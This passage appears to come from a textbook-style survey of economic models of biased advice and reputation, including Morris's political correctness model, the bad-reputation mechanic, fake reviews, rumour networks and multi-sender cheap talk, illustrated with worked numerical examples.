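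The limit doesn't hold if the receiver can punish the sender without hurting himself, for example by switching to an equally good action that she dislikes. It also matters less when she advises a long series of receivers, as in the models of very patient senders, because a receiver who forgives her today can't promise that later ones will.

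## How concern for reputation leads unbiased senders to lie

In the reputation models so far, biased senders sometimes told the truth to protect their reputations. An unbiased sender also cares about her reputation, because she wants the receiver to decide well and he will decide better in future if he trusts her. If a true report would make her look biased, she may lie now so that he believes her later.

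*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would oppose it too, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will suspect that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. If she expects to advise him often, she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgment, even though she cares only about good policy.

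### How a correct report can damage a reputation

Morris's model has two decisions, each with its own state, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Before each decision, the sender receives a private signal, which is right with probability γ, and then reports "favourable" or "unfavourable". The receiver's loss is the squared distance between his action and the state, so he chooses an action equal to his probability of state 1. He learns the first state before making the second decision. With probability λ = 1 − β, the sender is unbiased and has the same losses as the receiver. Otherwise, she is biased and wants his action to be as high as possible.

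Neither sender has a reputation to protect at the second decision, so if reports carry any information there, the unbiased sender reports her signal and the biased sender always reports "favourable".

Suppose they do the same at the first decision, with λ = 1/2 and γ = 3/4. If the state is 1, an unbiased sender says "favourable" three quarters of the time and a biased sender always does. The sender's reputation is the probability the receiver assigns to her being unbiased. It therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.5), or 0.43, after a favourable report that turns out to be right, and to 0.20 after one that turns out to be wrong. If she says "unfavourable", it rises to 1, because a biased sender would never say that.

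A favourable report hurts the sender's reputation even when she is right. Morris proves that this happens in every equilibrium where the first report carries information. If saying "favourable" didn't hurt the sender's reputation, a biased sender would lose nothing by saying it and would say it every time. But then it would be a sign of bias and would hurt her reputation after all.

### When the truth is worth its cost

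An unbiased sender with an unfavourable signal has no reason to lie, since the truth helps both the current decision and her reputation. With a favourable signal, she has to choose between helping the decision and protecting her reputation.

Her ideal action is then γ, because that is her own probability of state 1. If the receiver takes some other action a, her expected loss rises by (a − γ)². He discounts favourable reports because the sender may be biased, so when her reputation is λ, his action after such a report falls short of γ by

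D(λ) = (2γ − 1)(1 − λ) ÷ (2 − λ)

If she tells the truth at the first decision, his distrust causes her a loss of D(λ)². If she lies, he chooses 1 − γ, and her loss is (2γ − 1)². With the numbers above, these losses are 0.028 and 0.25, so telling the truth reduces her loss on the first decision by 0.222.

A lie makes him trust her fully at the second decision, where his distrust then costs her nothing. If she tells the truth, her reputation falls to λᵣ if she turns out to be right and to λ_w if she turns out to be wrong. This matters only if her second signal is also favourable, which happens half the time. Let x be the weight of the first decision relative to the second. She tells the truth if

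x[(2γ − 1)² − D(λ)²] ≥ ½[γD(λᵣ)² + (1 − γ)D(λ_w)²]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0186, so the first decision must have at least 0.0186 ÷ 0.222 ≈ 0.084 times the weight of the second. The table gives this minimum for other values of λ, still with γ = 3/4.

| Probability that the sender is unbiased (λ) | Reputation after "favourable", if right | Reputation after "favourable", if wrong | Minimum weight of the first decision |
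|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Truthful reporting is harder to sustain when a larger share of senders is biased. The minimum weight needed for truthful reporting approaches zero when almost every sender is unbiased, because one favourable report then has little effect on a sender's reputation, and it approaches 1/6 when almost every sender is biased.

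These figures hold only if biased senders always say "favourable", as they do here when they care equally about both decisions. If they care ten times as much about the second decision, they lie about only 29% of their unfavourable signals. A favourable report is then weaker evidence of bias, and an unfavourable one no longer proves that the sender is unbiased. At λ = 1/2, the minimum weight falls from 0.084 to about 0.02. Biased senders who protect their own reputations therefore make it easier for unbiased senders to tell the truth.

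In the drug example, the receiver can only prescribe or not prescribe, so a small loss of reputation matters only if it raises his probability that the sender is biased above the critical share. Suppose biased senders always say "favourable" and signals are right 90% of the time, which puts the critical share at 23%. If 20% of senders are biased, a correct favourable report raises the receiver's probability that this sender is biased to 22%, so he will still listen to her next time. He would stop listening only if a favourable report turned out to be wrong. An unbiased sender then tells the truth as long as the first drug matters at least 5% as much as the second.

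If 22% of senders are biased, even a correct favourable report raises the receiver's probability that the sender is biased to 24%, and he stops listening to her. An unbiased sender will then report good news about the first drug truthfully only if that drug matters at least half as much as the second. She therefore has much more reason to hide good news when the share of biased senders is close to the critical level than when it is well below it.

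### Why the reports can become worthless

If the receiver expects some unbiased senders to lie, the others have more reason to lie too. With λ = 1/2 and γ = 3/4 as before, suppose that he expects unbiased senders to hide a fifth of their favourable signals. Both reports are then less informative about the state, so telling the truth reduces an unbiased sender's loss on the first decision by only 0.142, down from 0.222. A favourable report is also a stronger sign of bias than before, which raises the reputational gain from lying. The minimum weight on the first decision needed for truth-telling therefore rises to 0.14. If the first decision weighs 0.1 times as much as the second, an unbiased sender will tell the truth when the receiver expects her to, but will prefer to hide all her favourable signals when he expects her to hide a fifth of them.

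If unbiased senders hid all their favourable signals, only biased senders would say "favourable". The receiver would then know that anyone who said it was biased, so biased senders would have reason to say "unfavourable" as well, and the reports would be babbling, meaning that they would carry no information.

Morris proves that no information gets through at the first decision if it matters little enough compared with the second. An unbiased sender would then make a favourable report only if it barely harmed her reputation, which requires biased and unbiased senders to report in almost the same way. But then a favourable report would be good evidence of state 1, and a biased sender could raise the action while barely harming her reputation. She would therefore report "favourable" every time, and the two would no longer report in almost the same way.

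Oddly, a stronger wish to stand apart from biased senders ends up making it impossible to do so. In models where a signal imposes a fixed loss on the sender, a sender who cares more about separating herself will accept a larger loss, which makes separation easier. Here the loss from saying "unfavourable" depends on how the receiver interprets it. As more senders say it regardless of what they know, it does less damage to the current decision, so more senders are willing to say it. Morris notes that if the receiver let the sender make the decision herself, an unbiased sender could choose an action so low that no biased sender would be willing to copy it.

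A longer relationship doesn't reliably help. Morris studies a version with an endless series of decisions of varying importance. In equilibria where a better reputation is always worth more to the sender, she babbles whenever the current decision is unimportant enough. If all decisions matter equally, a very patient unbiased sender can still have a reason to lie when her reputation is poor, but Morris's example of this requires a condition on payoffs that the squared losses used here don't meet.

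### When the problem disappears

Morris's result depends on senders sometimes making honest mistakes. If every sender knew the state for certain, the receiver could treat any false report as proof of bias. Biased and unbiased senders who cared enough about the second decision would then all tell the truth in some equilibrium. The threat of being judged biased would also work if the sender could prove afterwards what her signal had been.

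Whether an unbiased sender lies also depends on the direction of the bias. If biased senders' interests are opposed to the receiver's, as in the models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque, they do most harm by being wrong. A correct report, high or low, therefore improves a sender's reputation, and an unbiased sender can tell the truth. She can also do so if biased senders are equally likely to want high and low actions, because neither report is then a sign of bias. This second result fails when there are more than two possible signals, because extreme reports in both directions then look suspicious and unbiased senders move their reports towards the middle.

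A sender who values the truth for its own sake has a reason to tell it even when the receiver doesn't believe her. Her aversion to lying doesn't weaken as other senders start to lie, so she can more easily distinguish herself from biased senders.

The receiver in the model can't reward accurate advice or commit in advance to how he will respond to reports. If he could do either, he generally would. Morris thinks the model fits public debate best, where the speaker and the listener have no other dealings.

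### Whether the receiver should keep track of reputations

Morris works out how reputation affects the receiver by comparing him with one who can't see how the sender behaved at the first decision. Reputation helps the receiver in two ways. It makes biased senders less willing to lie (the discipline effect), and it gives him information about whether the sender is biased (the sorting effect). But it also hurts him by leading unbiased senders to hide what they know (the political correctness effect).

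Any of the three effects can be the largest. If the first decision matters at least as much as the second, there is an equilibrium in which unbiased senders tell the truth and the receiver gains from keeping track of the sender's reputation. If the first report is uninformative (babbling), keeping track neither disciplines biased senders nor helps the receiver tell them from unbiased ones, so he only loses by it.

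In the example with λ = 1/2, γ = 3/4 and biased senders who always say "favourable", sorting lowers the receiver's expected loss on the second decision from 0.229 to 0.225. If the first report becomes babbling, his loss on the first decision rises from 0.229 to 0.25. But unbiased senders have to depart from the truth only when the first decision weighs less than 0.084 times as much as the second, so this increase is less than 0.002 on the scale of the second decision. Morris makes the same general point that concern for reputation stops unbiased senders from conveying information when the current decision matters least. The total harm could still be large if the receiver faces many such decisions.

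### Hard facts and deliberate provocation

Political correctness can persist even when senders can prove what they say. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, studies senders who can withhold evidence but can't invent it. The content of the evidence doesn't reveal the sender's motives, but her having it may. Suppose half of senders are biased, and biased senders find evidence 60% of the time while unbiased ones find it 30% of the time, perhaps because they don't look as hard. If all senders disclosed what they found, disclosure would lower a sender's reputation from 50% to 33%, and silence would raise it to 64%.

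In one of Orzach's cases, a sender who cares enough about her reputation stays silent about a favourable state because disclosing it would suggest that she is biased, even though the receiver, the unbiased sender and the biased sender would all prefer the receiver to know. If unbiased senders are more likely to find evidence, disclosure instead suggests that the sender is unbiased, and enough concern for reputation makes everyone disclose.

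Orzach's remedy is for the sender to commit to a disclosure rule before she sees the data, as a researcher does by registering a study with a journal that will enforce the plan. The receiver can then treat any plan short of full disclosure as a sign of bias, so if senders care enough about their reputations, they all choose full disclosure. Because they choose before they know the results, the receiver learns nothing about their motives when they later disclose an awkward one, and concern for reputation no longer keeps them silent.

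In Morris's model, an unbiased sender never says "favourable" when her signal is unfavourable. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, show that she may do so if there is a third decision and some senders are honest whatever the consequences. In their model, senders know the state, and a biased sender may truthfully report bad news so that the receiver takes her for an honest one. If looking honest matters enough to the biased sender, an unbiased sender can set herself apart by falsely reporting good news, because the biased sender won't give up the chance of looking honest to copy her.

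A sender may give an unpopular opinion she doesn't hold in order to build her reputation. Chen and Ishida prove that this can't happen with only two decisions, where she has just one chance to build it. With three decisions it can happen, and it can even help the receiver, because he learns early whether she is biased.

### The honest mechanic who loses all his customers

In Morris's model, the receiver always hears the report and takes some action. If he could refuse to deal with the sender at all, her concern for reputation could do far more damage. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a model in which this concern destroys all the value of the relationship. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) describe that model as a story about a car mechanic.

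Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what his customers want, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs he has done before, but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose a customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair and -3 from the wrong one. She hires the mechanic only if she is at least 75% sure he will do the right repair, the same threshold as in the drug example.

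Suppose good mechanics always did the right repair. Customers would then hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he was bad was at most 50%. A good mechanic would replace half of the engines he sees and a bad one would replace all of them, so each replacement would double the odds that the mechanic is bad. If that chance started at 10%, four replacements in a row would raise it to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, after which nobody would hire him.

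A good mechanic who has replaced three engines in a row may find that the next car also needs one. If he replaces it, he loses his business. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he proves that he isn't a bad mechanic, and customers will trust him from then on. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, shows when he prefers the tune-up. With these payoffs, the next customer must be worth at least 80% as much to him as the present one.

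The fourth customer can work out that a good mechanic would give her a tune-up whatever her car needed, so he would be right only half the time, and a bad mechanic would do no better. She therefore stays away, so the third engine replacement already ends the mechanic's business. He then has the same reason to avoid replacing a third engine, and the third customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so nobody ever hires him. If the initial chance that he is bad were 1%, it would take seven engine replacements instead of four to drive customers away, but still nobody would hire him.

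This argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Without that assumption, some customers may hire him in equilibrium, but Wolitzky reports that a good mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as he becomes more patient.

In Morris's model, concern for reputation silences the sender only on minor questions. The mechanic loses all his business because he cannot show customers who stay away that he is honest. Ely and colleagues find that this kind of collapse happens only if customers are free to stay away and anything the mechanic could do to make them want to hire him carries some risk of looking like the work of a bad mechanic.

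Mechanics who are honest whatever the consequences can prevent the market's collapse only if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, customers always hire if more than half of mechanics are honest in this way. Wolitzky explains that when honest and bad mechanics are both rare and most mechanics are good but strategic, the honest ones must vastly outnumber the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

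A customer who expects to return many times can also prevent the bad reputation effect. She is willing to risk a few bad repairs to find out what kind of mechanic she has, and Ely and Välimäki show that she and the mechanic can avoid the losses when both are patient. Limiting customers' memory helps less, according to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*. Customers who see only a few recent repairs don't drive a good mechanic to do useless tune-ups, but they also learn too little from his record to change their decisions. If they see many recent repairs, the bad reputation effect returns.

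Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, finds that people don't harm others merely to look good, but some do when a good image will earn them more in later interactions.

### Lies that help the receiver choose an adviser

If reputation makes every sender tell the truth, the receiver decides well now but doesn't learn who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti (2019), in *Good Lies*, ask whether he might be better off if some senders lied. In their model, he doesn't know whether the sender is biased or whether she is able. After seeing whether her first report was right, he keeps her or picks a new sender at random. The sender at the second decision has no reputation left to protect, so she is useful to him only if she is both able and unbiased.

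Suppose half of senders are able and always right, the other half only guess, and half of each group are biased. If everyone reports her signal at the first decision, the receiver keeps a sender who was right and replaces one who was wrong. This removes some guessers, but it replaces biased and unbiased senders at the same rate. The chance that his sender at the second decision is both able and unbiased rises from 25% to 31.3%.

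If biased senders instead lie about half of their unfavourable signals, they are wrong more often, so the receiver replaces more of them. He still keeps all able, unbiased senders, because they are always right. The chance that he has a useful sender for the second decision rises to 32.8%.

That gain is small, and it comes with worse advice at the first decision. On Pavesi and Scotti's scale, where a useful sender is worth 1, he loses 0.125 from the lies at the first decision and gains 0.016 at the second. In this example, the lies leave him better off only if the second decision matters more than eight times as much as the first, which would make the first little more than a trial.

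Pavesi and Scotti find that lies can improve the choice of adviser only if biased senders lie strictly more than unbiased ones. If biased senders tell the truth, lies by unbiased senders never help. An unbiased sender who hides good news reveals something about her motives but makes it harder to judge her ability, so the receiver may replace an adviser he should have kept.

The helpful lies occur only when senders care moderately about the future. In the example, everyone can tell the truth if senders put at least 60% of their weight on their later payoff. At about 57%, biased senders misreport half of their unfavourable signals. A receiver who cares mainly about later decisions could therefore be worse off under a policy that made senders care more about their careers.

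Uncertainty about ability also removes Morris's most pessimistic result. In Pavesi and Scotti's model, some information always gets through when senders care a great deal about their reputations, because a correct report shows ability and the receiver fires senders who are wrong. But their unbiased sender cares only about her own fees and would give the receiver bad advice if it paid, whereas Morris's may lie even though she cares only about the receiver's decisions.

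## Many senders with independent biases

A receiver who doubts one sender can ask another. Suppose n senders in the drug example all know whether the drug works, and each is biased upward with probability β, independently of the others. A single unfavourable report proves that the drug doesn't work, because only an honest sender would give it. When the drug doesn't work, all n reports are favourable only if all n senders are biased, which has probability βⁿ. The receiver's belief after n favourable reports is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + βⁿ), and the critical share becomes

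β* = (1/3)^(1/n)

For other priors and thresholds, the critical share for a single report replaces the 1/3.

| Number of senders | Critical share if the receiver must be 75% sure | Critical share if he must be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

If each of n senders is biased with probability β, the receiver's average gain from acting only on unanimous favourable reports is 0.5 − 1.5βⁿ. When half of senders are biased, one sender is useless to him, but two give him a gain of 0.125 and five a gain of about 0.45, close to the 0.5 he would get from an honest sender. Biased senders gain nothing by reporting differently, because a biased sender's report matters only when all the others are favourable, and then she wants hers to be favourable too.

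Independence is essential here. If a drug company had bribed either all ten senders or none of them, the receiver would learn no more from ten favourable reports than from one.

### When honest senders make mistakes

Unanimity is too strict a test if honest senders are sometimes wrong. Suppose they are right 80% of the time. The receiver can then rely on a single report only if at most 9% of senders are biased. If a share β of senders is biased, the average share of favourable reports is 0.8 + 0.2β in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.8β in state 0. These shares differ for every β below 1, so a receiver who knows β and collects enough reports can work out the state from the share that are favourable.

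The last column of the table shows roughly how many reports he needs to keep his error rate to about 5% in either state, based on a normal approximation.

| Biased share | Favourable reports in state 1 | Favourable reports in state 0 | One favourable report multiplies the odds by | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 8 |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 19 |
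| 75% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 46 |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 127 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 1.006 | 1,350 |

Favourable reports lose almost all their value as β rises. An unfavourable report always divides the odds by four, because only an honest sender would make one, but bias makes such reports rarer. When most senders are biased, the receiver is in effect counting the few unfavourable reports, and the total number of reports he needs is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − β). If the honest share falls from 10% to 1%, he needs about ten times as many.

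So if reports are cheap and the receiver knows β, no biased share short of 100% stops him from learning the state.

### When the receiver doesn't know the biased share

Suppose the receiver reads thousands of reports and 80% of them are favourable. He would see this if the drug works and no senders are biased. He would also see it if the drug doesn't work and 75% of senders are biased, since all of the biased senders and a fifth of the honest ones would report favourably. Reading more reports will only confirm the 80% figure, which fits both cases.

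If he initially thought that these were the only two possible shares of biased senders, his final confidence that the drug works equals the probability he initially gave to there being no biased senders. If he gave that a 50% chance, he ends up 50% sure that the drug works, which is where he started. If he gave it a 90% chance, he ends up 90% sure.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse the general form of this problem. They call it an identification problem, because the same long-run frequency of signals can arise in more than one state. With unlimited data, a person's final odds equal his prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods he had assigned to the observed frequency in each state.

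Their formula gives a simple answer if the receiver initially considers every biased share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The frequency of favourable reports can then be anything from 80% to 100% in state 1, and anything from 20% to 100% in state 0. A frequency below 80% proves that the drug doesn't work. Any frequency above 80% is four times as likely in state 1, so it leaves him 80% sure that the drug works, as would one favourable report from a sender he knew to be honest. He acts whenever the frequency is above 80%, which includes a quarter of the cases where the drug doesn't work. His average gain is 0.125, compared with 0.5 if he knew the biased share.

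He can learn the state for sure without knowing the exact share, as long as he is certain that it is below 75%. Bad drugs then always get fewer than 80% favourable reports. The limit on the share is (2γ − 1) ÷ γ, where γ is the accuracy of honest senders. It is 89% when honest senders are right 90% of the time and 33% when they are right 60% of the time.

The kind of bias also matters. If biased senders are equally likely to want high and low actions, their biases cancel out and the majority is right in the long run, whatever share of senders is biased. If biased senders are opposed to the receiver and every sender knows the state, the receiver needs to know whether the opposed senders make up more or less than half of the total. For example, if 70% of reports are favourable, it could be that the drug works and 30% of senders are opposed, or that it doesn't work and 70% are.

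The receiver could also estimate the biased share by asking the same population about drugs whose effects he already knows. If 80% of senders recommend a drug he knows is useless, he can conclude that 75% of them are biased, provided they don't realise he is testing them.

Acemoglu and colleagues mainly study whether two people who see the same signals will come to agree. They show that each person can be almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other won't. Suppose one expects 80% of signals to be correct and the other expects 82%. Each allows for an error of half a percentage point either way, and for a tiny chance that the signals are uninformative. If 80% of the signals point to one state, the first person becomes nearly sure of that state, while the second decides the signals are probably uninformative and keeps his prior. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, their final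 beliefs differ by at least about a third.

That example relies on each person being very sure about the margin of error. In Acemoglu and colleagues' more standard cases, the result depends on how likely people think it is that signal frequencies will differ greatly from what they expect. If they think large surprises are extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution, a little uncertainty about the signals causes little disagreement. If they give large surprises more weight, as under a Pareto distribution, substantial disagreement can remain however small the uncertainty is. Even then, beliefs can stay close for a long time before diverging, so a receiver who sees only a moderate number of reports may not face this problem.

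More good news can also make people less confident. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers there would impress her, and one with five would impress her more, but one with 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

### How fake reviewers choose their scores

*Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2020) studies readers who see a long series of reviews, some of them fake. The model is like Knapp's with alert consumers, except that the product is either good or bad, and an honest score, between 0 and 1, is only a noisy signal of the product's quality.

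In the paper's main example, an honest score of x is x ÷ (1 − x) times as likely if the product is good as if it is bad. Without fakes, a score of 0.9 would multiply a reader's odds that the product is good by nine. Fake reviewers again spread their scores over a range above some cutoff. They use the highest scores most often, because those would otherwise be the most persuasive, until every score in the range is equally persuasive. When a quarter of reviews are fake, the cutoff is 2/3 and any score above it doubles the odds.

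Solving their equations for other shares gives a cutoff of 1 ÷ (1 + √β), the same as in Knapp's model with uniform quality. Any score above the cutoff multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ √β.

A fake reviewer uses the same strategy whatever readers already believe, because a score that is better news than another for a reader with one prior is also better news for a reader with any other prior. Earlier reviews therefore don't affect what she writes, and she has no reason to hold back early on if she posts many times. Glazer and colleagues use this to prove that the equilibrium is unique and that each new review, on average, moves readers towards the truth.

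The fakes do slow readers' learning. The table applies the model to the same example. It shows the speed of learning, defined as the average change in the reader's log odds towards the truth, as a percentage of its value without fakes.

| Share of fake reviews | Cutoff | Most that one review can multiply the odds by | Speed of learning if the product is good | Speed of learning if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
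| 10% | 0.76 | 3.2 | 55% | 82% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 1.4 | 20% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 1.05 | 3% | 7% |

If a quarter of reviews are fake positive ones, readers need about 2.7 times as many reviews to become as sure that a good product is good as they would be if all reviews were honest. For a bad product, they need about 1.6 times as many to be equally sure that it is bad. The increase is larger for good products because fake positive reviews make positive reviews weaker evidence, but not negative ones.

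Some fake reviewers may instead want to damage a competitor's product, so they choose scores below a second cutoff. In one of Glazer and colleagues' examples, 5% of reviews are fake praise and 24% are fake criticism. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds by four, while a score below 1/3 only halves them.

### Why filtering by score doesn't help

Glazer and colleagues prove that a review platform that knows only each review's score can't help readers by deleting extreme reviews or merging several scores into one, even if it commits to its policy in advance.

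Suppose that a quarter of reviews are fake and the platform replaces all scores with "thumbs up" for those above 1/2 and "thumbs down" for those below. All fake reviewers will then choose thumbs up, so a thumbs up will multiply the odds by 1.86, compared with 2 for a high score before the change. A thumbs down will divide the odds by three, whether the reviewer was mildly disappointed or hated the product. Merging only the scores above 2/3 would change nothing, because readers already treat those scores alike.

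Such a policy could help only if it made fake reviewers less persuasive without losing as much information from honest ones. But fake reviewers respond by choosing whichever scores are most persuasive under the new policy, and honest reviewers' scores become less detailed.

The proof doesn't apply to a platform that can identify fakes in some other way, for example by checking whether the reviewer bought the product. Removing reviews on that basis lowers the share of biased reviews, which helps readers. The proof also assumes that readers are alert. In Knapp's model, where some readers are naive, even honest reviewers have a reason to adjust their scores.

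Detailed scores may also help readers who don't know how many reviews are fake. In the example, fake reviewers who want to promote a product never give scores below 1/2, however many of them there are. Among honest scores below 1/2, a quarter are below 1/4 if the product is good, compared with 58% if it is bad. With enough reviews, readers could therefore judge the product from its low scores alone. However, fake reviewers might change their behaviour if readers didn't know how many there were. Glazer and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect fake reviewers who post repeatedly would also try to make fakes seem rare.

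### When people pass on a message

Several people may repeat a report that came from a single source. Bloch, Demange and Kranton (2014), in *Rumors and Social Networks*, ask when someone who cares about the truth should pass on a message that a biased person may have started. In their model, a group votes on a decision and chooses the high action with probability equal to the share of votes for that action. Unbiased people want the decision to match the state, and the bias is again upward. The prior probability of state 1, π, is below 1/2.

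One person, chosen at random, may learn the state and send a message to her neighbours. Each person who receives it can pass it on or block it, but can't change it. The network has no loops, so a message can reach each person by only one route. Everyone knows the shape of the network and who is biased.

An unbiased person passes on a favourable message if she thinks it is more likely true than false. She knows which neighbour it came from but not who started it, so she considers everyone whose messages would reach her through that neighbour. She passes it on if the biased share of those people is at most π ÷ (1 − π), which is the critical share for a single report when the threshold is 50%.

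For example, suppose eight people stand in a line and only the fifth is biased. The fourth person hears from the four people after her, one of whom is biased, and passes on their favourable messages if π is at least 20%. The sixth person hears from the five people before her, one of whom is biased, and needs π to be only about 17%. If π is 18%, favourable messages can therefore travel from the start of the line to the end, but not from the end to the start.

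If people could instead broadcast anonymously to the whole group, each listener would know only that one of the seven others was biased, and would believe favourable messages if π was at least 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 20%, anonymous broadcasting works better than the network because it doesn't concentrate suspicion on messages from one direction. Below 12.5%, broadcasting fails completely, while people in the network can still exchange messages with unbiased neighbours and block the biased person's messages. Bloch and colleagues conclude that a network can act as a filter when bias is too common for public messages to be credible.

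Biased people may do worse if there are more of them. The table applies the model to the same line when π is 26% and someone is almost certain to learn the state.

| Biased people in the line | Chance that the group chooses the high action |
|---|---|
| The fifth | 43% |
| The fourth and fifth | 32% |
| The third and sixth | 58% |

When the fourth person also becomes biased, she is certain to vote for the high action. But two fifths of the people behind any message that passes through the biased pair are now biased, so their unbiased neighbours block it. If the two biased people are further apart, no unbiased person receives messages with more than a third biased people behind them, and everyone passes on every favourable message. In models where opinions spread like a disease, adding biased people always helps their side, because nobody judges whether a message is credible.

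This filtering requires people to know a lot about each other. Someone who doesn't know who is biased further along the line would have to guess which messages to block.

People can also change a message as they pass it on. In *Word of Mouth when Talk is Cheap* (Redlicki, 2015), consumers who are either enthusiastic or sceptical about a new product tell each other about its quality. An equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth exists only if the two types have similar enough preferences and neither makes up too much of the population. Another equilibrium always exists, in which people tell the truth to their own type and send uninformative messages to the other.

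### Messages that travel a long way

Small distortions add up when a message passes through many people. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies a receiver who hears from many independent sources, each through a separate chain of people. At each step, bias or a mistake may turn an unfavourable message into a favourable one, or the reverse.

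Suppose that at each step an unfavourable message has a 10% chance of becoming favourable, and a favourable message has a 5% chance of becoming unfavourable. After one step, 95% of messages are favourable in state 1 and 10% in state 0. After 20 steps, 68% and 64% are. A receiver who knows these rates can still tell the states apart if he has enough sources, but by Jackson and colleagues' formula each extra step raises the number he needs by about 38%, even if no messages get lost.

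If he isn't sure of the rates, he faces the same identification problem as before. When the state is 0 and just under 12% of unfavourable messages change at each step, instead of 10%, 68% of messages will again be favourable after 20 steps. Jackson and colleagues prove that any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, however small, prevents a receiver from learning anything in the limit as the chains get longer, no matter how fast the number of sources grows.

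A receiver who is close to the sources can still learn, because the difference between the states is then large compared with his uncertainty about the rates. People at different distances can therefore end up with different beliefs even if they start with the same prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents a theorem by Robert Aumann that rules out such disagreement when people's beliefs are common knowledge. But Jackson and colleagues point out that any noise in people's conversation prevents this common knowledge. A distant receiver does better if he can tell how far each message has travelled, because he can then compare messages from different distances to help estimate the rates of distortion.

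## Competing senders who know the same facts

When many senders had independent biases, the honest ones supplied all the information. But even if every sender is biased, the receiver can sometimes learn the truth by checking their reports against each other.

Suppose two senders both know whether the drug works, both want it prescribed either way, and lying carries no penalty. The receiver prescribes only if both say "favourable". If the drug doesn't work and one sender says so, the other can't get it prescribed by lying, so she may as well tell the truth too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, even though both are certain to be biased and either one alone would give the receiver no information.

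The equilibrium is fragile because any chance that one sender will lie is enough to make the other lie too. A sender who says "favourable" about a bad drug loses nothing if the other tells the truth, and gets the prescription if the other lies. The equilibrium also depends on the senders reporting at the same time. If the second sender heard the first one's report, the first could say "favourable" about a bad drug and count on the second to agree.

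### Like and opposed biases

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two biased experts who report one after the other. They find no equilibrium in which the receiver learns everything. The receiver always gains from consulting both experts when their biases are opposed, but never when they are biased in the same direction. With opposed biases, he may learn everything if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate.

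Crawford and Sobel's model shows why opposed biases help the receiver. A single sender with an upward bias of 0.12 leaves him with an expected loss of at least 0.035. Her low reports are easy to believe, and so are high reports from a sender with a downward bias. If he consults one of each, there is an equilibrium in which the first tells him whether the state is below 0.17 and the second tells him whether it is above 0.83, which reduces his expected loss to 0.024.

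This works because each sender's interests partly overlap with the doctor's. In the drug example, if one sender always wants the prescription and the other never does, no cheap talk from either can make the doctor prescribe.

When the senders report at the same time, the receiver can ask both for the exact state and punish them if they disagree. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, work out when such punishments can support full revelation. Full revelation is always possible if both senders are biased upward, because the receiver can believe the lower report.

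Senders with opposed biases are harder to punish. Suppose one sender is biased upward by 0.2 and reports 0.51, while the other is biased downward by 0.2 and reports 0.50. Either the state is 0.50 and the upward-biased sender lied, or the state is 0.51 and the downward-biased sender lied. To deter the first lie, the receiver has to avoid every action between 0.50 and 0.90, since the upward-biased sender prefers all of these to 0.50 when the state is 0.50. To deter the second, the receiver has to avoid every action between 0.11 and 0.51. So when the reports differ by only 0.01, the receiver must choose an action of at most 0.11 or at least 0.90.

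If two opposed senders each have a bias of 0.3, they cannot reveal everything. When one reports 0.55 and the other 0.45, no action between 0 and 1 lets the receiver deter both possible lies. Ambrus and Takahashi's condition is that opposed senders can reveal everything in this model only if the sizes of their biases add up to at most 1/2.

### When the state has several dimensions

The receiver may be able to avoid such punishments if he needs to know more than one number. Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) proves that full revelation is generically possible with several dimensions and more than one sender, however large the conflict of interest. Each sender reports only on matters where her interests coincide with the receiver's.

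Ambrus and Takahashi explain the construction with a policymaker who must divide a budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more spent on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants more spent on the military. Neither is biased about healthcare. The policymaker lets the right-wing analyst's report determine education spending and the left-wing analyst's report determine military spending, and healthcare gets the rest.

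The left-wing analyst would like more for education, but her report can't affect it. She can only move money between the military and healthcare, and there she wants the same split as the policymaker. Likewise, the right-wing analyst can only move money between education and healthcare, and agrees with the policymaker on that split. Both therefore tell the truth. The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, because the reports then don't cover everything the policymaker needs to know.

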